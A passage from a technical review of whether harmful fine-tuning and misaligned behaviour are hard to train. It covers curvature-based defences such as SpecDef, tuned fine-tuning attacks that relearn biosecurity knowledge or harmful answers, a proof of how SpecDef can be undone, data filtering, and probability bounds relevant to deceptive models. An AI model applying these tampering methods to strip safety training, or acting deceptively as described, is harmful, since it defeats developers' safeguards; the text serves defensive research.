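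*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to large pretrained models. The developer changes the weights once, just before release, and an attacker then fine-tunes the released model. The threat model excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to copy the released model's abilities into another one.

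Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to make fine-tuning slow. Trapping the weights in a bad local minimum is impractical because such minima are rare and hard to find, and noise can help training escape them. Moving the weights far from any harmful solution has not worked because pretrained weights are already close to solutions for many tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, which forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate.

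The SpecDef method replaces one layer with two whose product equals the original. For example, a single weight w = 1 could be written as c·b, with b = 10,000 and c = 0.0001. The output does not change, but for an input of 1, a small change δ in c now changes the output by 10,000δ. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature with respect to c is therefore 10,000², or 100 million. Gradient descent on c then needs a learning rate below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

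SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor α and inserts a new layer that divides by α in the same directions. In most of the language-model experiments, it changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, took under 15 seconds. Even with α equal to one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point.

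The main theorem gives a lower bound on the largest curvature. The second derivatives of a network's output with respect to two different layers often contain the weight matrix of a third layer as a factor. If that matrix has a large singular value, the Hessian does too, provided the neighbouring factors do not cancel the relevant direction. In random three-layer networks with four inputs, increasing a singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the largest singular value of the output's Hessian from about 8 to 580 on average.

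The proof that SpecDef meets the theorem's conditions has a gap. It uses the derivatives with respect to the layers before and after the modified pair, but SpecDef leaves these derivatives unchanged because they contain the two modified matrices only as a product, which equals the original matrix. The curvature does rise in derivatives that involve just one of the two matrices, and the experiment with small networks measured derivatives of this type.

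### Does higher curvature slow training?

High curvature limits the learning rate, but it doesn't follow that training takes more steps. Rosati and colleagues connect the two with classical formulas. If L is an upper limit on the curvature and D is the initial distance to a point where the gradient is zero, gradient descent brings the size of the gradient down to ε within

(LD)²/ε² steps.

Nesterov's method, a form of momentum, brings a convex loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2LD²/ε) steps. Both step counts grow with L. Rosati and colleagues call them lower bounds, but their proofs show only that this many steps are enough.

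For a quadratic loss with a single direction, L = 100, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives 100 million steps and the second about 140. With a learning rate of 1/L, both methods actually reach the minimum in one step. Theorists have proved true lower bounds for methods that use only gradients, and Rosati and colleagues mention that no such method can improve on Nesterov's rate. But this is a worst-case result about specially constructed losses with many directions, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning a particular model is slow.

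In a model with one active direction, SpecDef causes no delay. Suppose the loss is (αa − y)²/2, where a is the trained weight and α is the inflation factor. The curvature is α² and the gradient is α times the current error. A step with learning rate 1/α² changes a by the error divided by α. This changes the output by the full error, so training finishes in one step however large α is.

The same cancellation appears in the guaranteed drop in loss per step, |g|²/(2L), from the earlier convergence proof. If an inflation multiplies the gradient g by α and L by α², the guaranteed drop does not change. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) criticises earlier work on immunisation on similar grounds, finding that even with a larger condition number, the loss can still fall fast if the harmful task's gradients are large near the released weights. It therefore proposes making those gradients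 small as well, so that the attacker starts on a plateau, and reports greater resistance to harmful fine-tuning in experiments.

Training is delayed if it also has to change a direction that SpecDef did not inflate. Suppose the loss has a second term, (b − z)²/2, with curvature 1. The inflated direction limits the shared learning rate to about 1/α², so the error in b shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/α² per step. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 46,000 steps for α = 100 and 460 million for α = 10,000. The delay therefore requires that the harmful task depend on uninflated directions and that the optimiser use roughly the same learning rate for inflated and uninflated directions.

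A lower limit on usable learning rates could also make SpecDef effective. Computers store weights with limited precision, so an update too small relative to its weight is lost to rounding. Rosati and colleagues write that many language models fail to learn below a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, and suggest choosing α near the inverse of that limit. Training would then diverge at higher rates and have no effect at lower ones.

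But the evidence for this limit comes from short runs. In the main experiment, training at rates below 10⁻⁶ did not succeed within 510 steps, but a longer run might have succeeded. The limit may also be lower after SpecDef than before, because the same change in a weight now has a larger effect on the output. Adam usually moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the single-weight example, a step of 10⁻⁶ would change the original output by one part in a million, but the same step in c would change the modified output by 1%.

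One of the paper's image experiments suggests that the limit does move. Rosati and colleagues took a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh, applied SpecDef with α = 10,000, and trained it for 50 passes through a set of Van Gogh-style images. After training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the model produced only black images. At 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, its similarity scores were not clearly different from those of an undefended model that had relearned the style. The lower rate therefore seems to have restored normal training without requiring more training steps. With α = 1,000,000, the defence still held at 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tested.

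### Relearning experiments

The largest comparison concerns unlearning, which means training a model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned published versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured accuracy on 255 others. The model is listed as Llama 3.1 in the results table but Llama 3 in the appendix. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps. The numbers below are average steps to 60% accuracy, from three runs per setting.

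| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | broke down | broke down | broke down | broke down |

ELM and RMU are unlearning methods, RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. At the lowest learning rate, three of these defences seem to hold. At five times that rate, none of them lasts much beyond a hundred steps. If the number of steps needed to break a defence were inversely proportional to the learning rate, breaking TAR would take about 630 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is more than the experiment allowed. Five further defences in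 the comparison failed in the same way at suitable rates.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a broader study. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine types of tampering, tuning the attacker's settings for each pair of model and attack. Most current defences that developers add during alignment training failed. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless the evaluators have tuned the attack, including its learning rate.

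SpecDef's row in the table should be read differently from the others. All its runs stopped after 10 steps because the model's perplexity had doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so the doubling means that training had damaged the model. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence, since an attacker wants a model that works. That is a reasonable way to judge a defence, but the experiment shows only that training fails at the learning rates tested. It doesn't measure how many steps an attacker would need at a stable learning rate, which is what the theory is about.

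### When the defence speeds up the attack

If α is too small to break training, SpecDef can make an attack faster. Rosati and colleagues trained models to answer harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, and stopped once a classifier rated more than 60% of the answers as harmful. A Llama model protected by RepNoise gave harmful answers 10% of the time after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. After they added SpecDef with α = 1,000, the same attack passed 60% in 40 steps, and none of the three runs broke down.

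Rosati and colleagues say this is expected with adaptive optimisers, because the gradients are larger and training speeds up as long as it stays stable. They intend SpecDef only for values of α high enough to make training diverge, but the required value depends on the model, the task and the attacker's settings. On an unprotected Llama 3.1 model and the BeaverTails task, α = 10,000 still left some runs intact at every learning rate except the highest, and only α = 1,000,000 broke all of them.

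The results for GPT-OSS-20B were similar. The attack used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Without SpecDef, the attack needed an average of 580, 236 and 193 steps at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, α = 1,000 reduced the average to 16 steps, though at least one run broke down. With α = 10,000, every run broke down at all three rates. The classifier tends to rate garbled text as harmful, so the harmfulness scores are hard to interpret where some runs broke down.

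Multiplying singular values by only 10 had a similar effect on the unlearned models. At a learning rate where they had resisted 510 steps of training, most of them now relearned the subject in fewer than 100. Rosati and colleagues take this as evidence that the older defences work by creating flat regions of the loss, which sharper curvature removes. A simpler effect could explain part of the result. If the same weight change has more influence on the output, multiplying the singular values acts much like raising the learning rate, which also defeated these defences. The Llama model without any defence also trained faster, in 20 steps instead of 100.

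### Optimisers that adjust for curvature

Preconditioning removes the delay in the quadratic example, so Rosati and colleagues tested three optimisers that use information about curvature or the structure of the weight matrices. On the relearning task, Sophia broke down in every run at α = 1,000, AdaHessian at α = 10,000 and Muon at α = 100,000. At its highest learning rate, Muon needed 316 steps without SpecDef but only 140 with α = 1,000.

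Another experiment trained a small network to separate 200 points on two intertwined spirals, a problem small enough to compute the full Hessian. After a search over learning rates and other settings, Adam's accuracy was 81% without SpecDef and 65% with it. With KFAC, which approximates curvature in blocks, accuracy fell from 84% to 62%. SpecDef had put most of the new curvature outside the diagonal of the Hessian, where methods that scale each weight separately cannot correct it.

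If training uses exact Newton steps, however, α has no effect on the network's outputs apart from rounding errors. Compared with the same network with an ordinary extra layer, SpecDef only rescales the weights of two neighbouring layers. This is a linear change of coordinates, and Newton's method produces the same sequence of outputs in any linear coordinates. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef slows even exact Newton steps, because the method's step count depends on how fast the curvature changes. But their formula again gives only a sufficient number of steps, so it does not show that fewer would fail. In the spiral experiment, Newton's method reached 62.5% accuracy before SpecDef and 62.1% after it. This is weak evidence either way, since the method learned little in both cases and the experiment used a damped version, for which the exact equivalence does not hold.

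The experiments therefore support only the claim that several practical optimisers fail on strongly modified models at the settings tested. They don't show that every efficient optimiser must fail.

### The limit of curvature as a defence

Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker can undo SpecDef. SpecDef changes how the weights represent a function without changing the function, so an attacker who knows this can change the representation again. Broadly, the attacker adds layers that keep the outputs the same but spread the inflated scaling more evenly, until ordinary learning rates work again. The attacker's work grows linearly with the number of added layers, which grows only with the logarithm of α, so squaring α roughly doubles the work.

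This theorem gives an upper bound on the resources an attack needs, which is enough to refute a claim of security. In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters, where SpecDef had changed all the layers, undoing it required a model about 4 times as large for α = 100,000 and about 10 times as large for α = 10 million. With the larger α, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That may deter a casual user, but a well-funded attacker could easily afford it.

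Rosati and colleagues proved that, in feed-forward networks with bounded inputs and ordinary activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature, not only SpecDef, is therefore open to the same kind of attack. The proof does not cover defences that rely on small gradients or missing knowledge, although Rosati and colleagues think that flat regions are even easier to undo.

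Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and security, where someone is. SpecDef could help with safety, for example by making it harder for a user to remove safety training by accident. But it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless fine-tuning that is a main reason for releasing open weights. Limiting the effect to harmful data would require inflating directions that only the harmful task uses, and Rosati and colleagues leave this to future work.

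### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) released models pretrained on data filtered in this way. Rosati and colleagues included the most strongly filtered model in their relearning test. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model reached only 48% accuracy after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps.

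These numbers are not directly comparable with the Llama results, because the model had different pretraining and its unfiltered counterpart also needed a learning rate of at least 10⁻⁵ to learn. The filtered model's resistance also depended on the attack's settings. With larger batches, it passed 60% in about 200 steps at the learning rate where the first attack had failed. Rosati and colleagues say that optimisers that adjust for curvature also defeated it easily, but they did not report the figures.

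Filtering looks more effective in studies that measure how much training text an attacker needs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until their loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model. They compared three kinds of filtering with RMU, the unlearning method from the table above. For the largest models, the attack needed the following amounts of text relative to RMU.

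| Defence | Text needed to undo it (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 |
| Keeping medical tokens but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
| Removing individual medical tokens | 13 |

The loss of the unlearned model dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved more gradually. RMU's disadvantage also grew with model size. But as models grew, undoing each defence took a smaller share of pretraining compute, so a larger model does not necessarily have a larger margin.

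Filtering depends on finding the dangerous material in the training data, and that material is often imperfectly labelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested SGTM, a method that steers what a model learns from labelled material into a set of parameters that the developer can later remove. Undoing SGTM took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering. To check that SGTM had not simply produced a worse model that learned everything slowly, they repeated the comparison with filtered models of equal general knowledge, and SGTM remained robust.

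Suppression also seems to be weaker if it starts later in training, a finding by Rathi and Radford that *DETER* (2026) cites. *DETER* also tries to suppress knowledge during pretraining and, like Rathi and Radford, tunes the attacker's learning rate before measuring resistance. Earlier defences looked strong because their evaluations skipped this step. *DETER* also cites work from 2026 in which filtering out text about biological threats remained effective under extensive adversarial fine-tuning.

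None of these results guarantees that a behaviour will be hard to train. If a model has learned nothing about a set of arbitrary facts, no optimiser can recover them without data that contains them. But an attacker with the relevant papers can supply that data, and the argument gives no minimum number of steps for learning the facts from it. The model may also have learned related skills from harmless text, which would make the missing facts easier to add.

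*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this limit precise. If pretraining uses only safe data, drawn independently of the harmful data, the resulting weights contain no information about the harmful sample, but this doesn't restrict the gradients or curvature an attacker will meet later. In the paper's experiments on the Deep Ignorance models, rescaling some attention weights without changing the model's outputs made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the strongly filtered one. For those runs and that training budget, the gap between the two models therefore cannot be due only to the information that filtering removed.

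## The probability that training enters a region of parameters

The bounds so far are on the number of steps or samples. A developer may also want to know how likely training is to reach a set of harmful weights. SGD is too complicated for an exact answer, so theorists usually study Langevin dynamics, whose long-run behaviour has a simple formula.

### Langevin dynamics and energy barriers

Over a short time h, Langevin dynamics changes the weights w by

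−h·∇L(w) + σ√h·ξ,

where L is the loss, σ is the strength of the noise, and ξ is a new list of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1.

To compare this with SGD, let s² be the variance of one weight's gradient across single examples. With batch size B and learning rate η, each SGD step adds noise with variance η²s²/B. One unit of time takes 1/η steps, so σ² = ηs²/B. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size therefore halves σ².

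The weights never stop moving, but their distribution settles into an equilibrium called the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to e^(−2L(w)/σ²). With σ² = 0.02, for example, a point with a loss 0.1 higher is about 22,000 times less likely. SGD would have the same equilibrium if its noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017).

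Reaching equilibrium can take extremely long. Suppose a single weight has loss h(w² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height h between them. At equilibrium the weight is equally likely to be near either minimum. But if it starts at −1 and the noise is low, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the average time to reach the other minimum as about

(1.1/h)·e^(2h/σ²).

For h = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the average crossing time is about 24,000 units. A run of 1,000 units therefore has about a 4% chance of crossing, although the equilibrium probability of being on the other side is 50%. Doubling the batch size would halve σ² and raise the average crossing time to about 540 million units.

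A high barrier around harmful weights would therefore be a strong hardness guarantee. But proving it would require finding the lowest path over the barrier in a space with billions of dimensions, and if the proof missed a single lower path, crossing would be exponentially faster than calculated.

### Oberman's bound for the end of training

Oberman avoids the problem of barriers by assuming, as the classical convergence proofs do, that the loss is strongly convex, with curvature between m and M in every direction. The loss then has only one minimum. He also assumes an energy gap, meaning that the loss at every point in the failure region A is at least Δ above its minimum value. The minimum therefore lies outside A, and the question is how often noise pushes the weights into A.

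The bound for the end of training is easiest to derive when A has a finite volume V. Inside A, the factor e^(−2L/σ²) is at most e^(−2Δ/σ²). To get a probability, this has to be divided by the total of the same factor over the whole space, which is at least (3.14σ²/M)^(d/2) for a model with d weights. The equilibrium probability π(A) is therefore at most

V·e^(−2Δ/σ²)/(3.14σ²/M)^(d/2).

With σ² = 2, M = 1, V = 1 and d = 100, this is below 10⁻³⁹ even without the energy gap. Oberman's theorem extends the argument to regions where the volume with loss below a given level grows like a fixed power of that level.

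The improvement with d can disappear for simple regions. Take the loss |w|²/2 and the region where the first weight is above 4. The other weights don't affect this region's probability, which is about 3 in 100,000 whether the model has one weight or a billion. The region's volume below a given loss grows roughly as that loss to the power d/2, which cancels the gain from higher dimension. This is a counterexample to Oberman, who lists regions defined by a few coordinates among those with exponentially small probability. A harmful behaviour that depends on one direction in weight space could plausibly have a region of this shape.

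The theorem also requires strong noise, with 3.14σ² above M. For weaker noise, Oberman gives a different bound, which is useful only if the energy gap Δ exceeds (M/m)·dσ²/4. For a quadratic loss, dσ²/4 is the average excess loss that the noise causes at equilibrium. If M/m is 10,000, the bound is therefore useful only if harmful weights have an excess loss more than 10,000 times that average.

### The bound along the path

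The equilibrium probability doesn't limit what happens earlier in training. For that, Oberman proves that the probability of being in A at time t is at most

π(A)·(1 + √(χ²/π(A))·e^(−mt)).

The number χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from equilibrium. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the equilibrium distribution, where r is the starting density divided by the equilibrium density.

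During training, strong convexity makes the root-mean-square size of r − 1 shrink from its initial value of √χ² at least as fast as e^(−mt). The probability of A differs from π(A) by the equilibrium average of (r − 1) times an indicator that is 1 inside A and 0 outside. The indicator has a root-mean-square size of √π(A). The average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so the difference is at most √(χ²·π(A))·e^(−mt).

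In Oberman's one-weight example, training starts at w = 10 and passes through the region from 4 to 6. The example shows why the bound has to be weak at first. With loss w²/2 and σ² = 2, the weight at time t is Gaussian with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t). The probability that the weight is in the region peaks near t = log 2, when the mean is 5 and the variance is 3/4, so the region extends 1.15 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

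| Time t | Mean weight | Probability of a weight between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.007% |
| equilibrium | 0 | 0.003% |

The peak is about 24,000 times the equilibrium probability. (Oberman gives a factor of about 100,000, using a rougher value for the equilibrium.)

Starting at exactly 10 makes χ² infinite, so the theorem does not apply. If the starting point is drawn from a distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1, χ² is about e⁵². The bound then falls below 1 only at t = 21 and reaches twice the equilibrium probability at t = 31. The actual probability gets that low at about t = 4.

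The delay is much longer in high dimensions because χ² usually grows exponentially with the number of weights. If a model has a billion weights, and each starts with half its equilibrium variance, the bound takes at least 72 million/m units of time to reach twice the equilibrium probability. With a learning rate of 1/M, this is at least 72 million × M/m steps. Developers usually stop training long before then.

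A different bound applies from the start of training. If the starting density is at most R times the equilibrium density everywhere, the probability of being in A never exceeds R·π(A). But in the same example, R is already about 10¹⁵ with only 100 weights.

### The shape of the region

Oberman tries to shorten the delay by taking the shape of A into account. He replaces m with a local rate that measures how fast the probability of A itself approaches equilibrium. With many weights and equal curvature in all directions, the equilibrium distribution concentrates on a thin shell around the minimum, and he works out the local rate for several regions:

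- A ball around the minimum has a local rate of 2m. However, it contains the minimum, so it cannot be a failure region under the energy-gap assumption.
- A small ball far outside the shell has a local rate of m, but the slow part of its approach is so weak that the rate is effectively 2m for a long time.
- A slice of the shell has a local rate of exactly m, because weights can move freely along the shell into the slice.

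In these cases the local rate therefore shortens the delay by at most half.

A slice of the shell can still have a low probability if the starting distribution is symmetric around the minimum and the curvature is equal in all directions. The distribution then stays symmetric, so the slice's probability never exceeds the fraction of directions it covers. Unequal curvature breaks the symmetry, because the noise spreads the weights further along flat directions than along steep ones. For a suitably scaled start, Oberman shows that this raises the slice's probability by a factor of at most (M/m)^(d/2). With M/m = 2 and d = 100, this factor is again about 10¹⁵, so the bound guarantees a low probability only if the slice covers far less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the directions.

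### What the model leaves out

SGD takes discrete steps, and its noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others. Oberman shows that part of his argument also holds for a discrete version of Langevin dynamics, but he does not analyse noise that varies with direction.

Strong convexity is also unrealistic for a whole training run. He intends it as a model of fine-tuning or late training, when the weights stay in one basin of the loss. The bound along the path also holds for some non-convex losses, with a rate smaller than m. If the loss differs from a strongly convex one by bumps of total height h, the rate can fall by a factor of e^(2h/σ²), the same exponential factor as in the barrier formula.

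The most serious limit for safety is still the energy gap requirement, which a deceptive model with a low loss does not meet. Oberman leaves such cases to other safeguards.

### The Scientist AI safety case

Oberman's paper supplies a model of training for a larger argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. *Safety from Honesty* proposes a system called the Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed dataset. Training rewards the predictor for accuracy and never for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

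A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of the harm above a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. The safety case divides predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss and defines two numbers. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction in any band. At every training step, the probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most

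C_bad·R_shell.

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C_bad·R_shell by definition, and averaging over the bands cannot make it larger. For example, if one random predictor in a billion were dangerous at every loss level, and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the bound would be one in a million.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, presents the result as a formal safety case. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the case depends on arguments that both are small.

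For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each. If each error had a 1% probability, independently of the others, all 10,000 would occur with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small volume among all predictors.

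An appendix to the safety case replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. If a predictor's errors form a random direction in a space of a million dimensions, 10,000 of which are relevant to the harm, then those 10,000 contain 1% of the total squared error on average, and the probability that they contain 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

Both calculations are too optimistic if the errors have a common cause. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so a single wrong rule, such as treating gradual manipulation as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had learned that rule, R_shell would be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues accept that their geometric estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, because these occupy a large volume.

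They argue that C_bad should be small because training receives no signal that distinguishes dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. However, training might favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if they tend to lie in flatter regions. The argument also does not cover reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the world. They suggest testing the claims by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

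### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

If SGD lowered the loss without favouring some networks over others with the same loss, C_bad would be 1. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S perfectly. P_SGD is the probability that a network trained by SGD computes f. P_B is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits S. This is a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of random networks as the prior.

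They used binary classification tasks, including images, film reviews and radar data, and identified each function by its predictions on a test set. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. Random weights almost never fit the training data, so they estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, which describe random networks exactly only in the limit of infinite width.

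The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, both for SGD and for variants such as Adam. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, and SGD mostly found the few functions with high P_B, which tended to be simple and to make few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason training mostly finds these functions, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects.

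This is good evidence about common outcomes but weak evidence about rare ones. If a function never appears in a million runs, we can infer only that its probability is probably below 3 in a million, while P_B might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A safety argument like the one for the Scientist AI depends on such rare outcomes. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every run that failed to fit the training data in time, so their results don't measure how long training takes. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width, found larger differences between SGD and the posterior.

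### The volume of a trained network

Nobody can train a million copies of a larger model, but researchers can estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given trained model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They defined its neighbourhood as the nearby weights whose predicted probabilities have an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.01 nats from the trained model's. They estimated that the probability of randomly drawing weights from this neighbourhood is about 1 in 10^(360,000,000).

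Yet ordinary training produced this model in one run, so a tiny volume is not evidence that a behaviour is hard to train. Volume can matter only when comparing solutions that training could reach with a similar loss.

The estimation method starts at the trained weights, moves in random directions, and measures the distance r at which the outputs become too different. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. With millions of dimensions, a few directions with unusually large r dominate this average. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, so the basic estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flat directions more often.

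The method is very unlikely to overestimate a volume by much, but it can underestimate one enormously. To show that a harmful region is improbable, a developer would need an upper limit on its volume, which the method can't provide. She would also have to include every other region with the same behaviour, whereas the method measures only the neighbourhood of a single setting of the weights.

The comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks had smaller volumes than networks that generalised well, and that a language model's volume shrank during training. They also cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

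### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the tradeoff between volume and loss in the Bayesian posterior. If L(w) is the average negative log-likelihood per sample at parameters w, the posterior after n samples is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL(w)). Apart from the prior, this is the equilibrium distribution of Langevin dynamics with σ² = 2/n.

Around a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks like c^λ as c approaches zero, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the permitted range is proportional to √c, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is a sum of d such terms, one for each weight, λ = d/2. The coefficient is lower if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ + 1)², the solutions form a curve, and the loss rises only when the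 weights leave that curve. Its λ is therefore 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1.

The posterior probability of a region around a solution comes mainly from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, because larger differences make e^(−nL) much smaller. These weights have a volume of about n^(−λ), so the region's share of the posterior is roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

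nL + λ log n,

and the posterior favours the region where it is lowest. A simple solution with a low λ can therefore win on small datasets despite its higher loss.

Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple one's, but its λ is 50 higher. The complex solution is favoured once 0.001n exceeds 50 log n, at about 670,000 samples.

| Samples n | Gain from lower loss, 0.001n | Cost of complexity, 50 log n | Approximate posterior odds |
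|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | 10²⁰⁷ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 660,000 | 660 | 670 | 22,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 680,000 | 680 | 671 | 5,000 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | 10¹³⁴ to 1 for the complex solution |

The preference changes abruptly, but the exact number of samples at which it changes is uncertain because the formula leaves out smaller terms. Each unit of difference in those terms moves the crossover by about 1,100 samples. The crossover also depends strongly on the difference in loss. If that difference were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the complex solution would need about 8 million samples to be preferred.

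*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses this trade-off to explain how training could produce a misaligned model even if the data favour an aligned one. If the aligned solution is more complex, the misaligned one may have a higher posterior probability until there is enough data. The trade-off could also make deception unlikely. If deception raised λ by 50 and lowered the loss by no more than 0.001, its posterior probability would be extremely low at 100,000 samples. To rely on this, a developer would need to know the λ of every deceptive solution with a comparable loss, including ones that nobody has found.

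### How far SGD follows the posterior

Researchers usually estimate λ by running Langevin dynamics near the trained weights. If the weights are distributed in proportion to e^(−nL) around a solution, their average excess loss is about λ/n, so multiplying the measured excess by n gives λ. The sampler must first reach a local equilibrium, which takes many passes through the data, according to Scherlis and Belrose.

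Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that such measurements have been a useful guide to how networks develop. They cite studies by Hoogland and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, in which small transformer language models learned which words tend to follow each other before they learned longer sequences and nested brackets. This is broadly what one would expect if training moved from simple to complex solutions. Scherlis and Belrose note that λ can also fall during training, which they associate with a network consolidating what it has learned. These observations show how λ changes within a run, but testing whether SGD selects solutions with the probabilities the posterior assigns them would require comparing the outcomes of many runs.

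There are several reasons to expect SGD's distribution over weights to differ from the Bayesian posterior. Near a minimum, the equilibrium variance of the weights in a direction with curvature k and noise σ² is σ²/(2k). In the posterior, this variance is inversely proportional to k. But if σ² is proportional to k, SGD spreads equally far in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed that, with suitable settings, SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate the posterior around one optimum. It did not show that ordinary training reaches distant solutions with the probabilities the posterior gives them.

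Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They consider a weaker assumption more realistic, namely that SGD reaches each basin with probability proportional to its volume but does not follow the posterior within a basin.

The worked example shows why moving between basins could be difficult. At 670,000 samples, the matching Langevin dynamics has very little noise. If leaving the simple solution requires crossing a barrier only 0.0001 above its loss, the exponential factor in the crossing time is e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹. The posterior would switch to the complex solution near this sample size, but Langevin dynamics that started near the simple solution would stay there. SGD might do better because it starts elsewhere or has different noise, but the free energy gives no information about either.

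Parity gives a clearer counterexample. When the label is the parity of 10 secret bits out of 100 input bits, a network with 11 hidden neurons and about 1,120 weights can compute it exactly. Its λ is at most half the number of weights, or about 560. If L is half the squared error, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/2, while the parity solution has a loss of 0. Ignoring smaller terms, the parity solution therefore has the lower free energy after about 10,000 samples. But SGD could need trillions of examples for a single informative step. The posterior does not depend on how hard a solution is to find, so a high posterior probability cannot show that training will reach a desired behaviour such as honest debate.

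## Reinforcement learning when the target behaviour is rare

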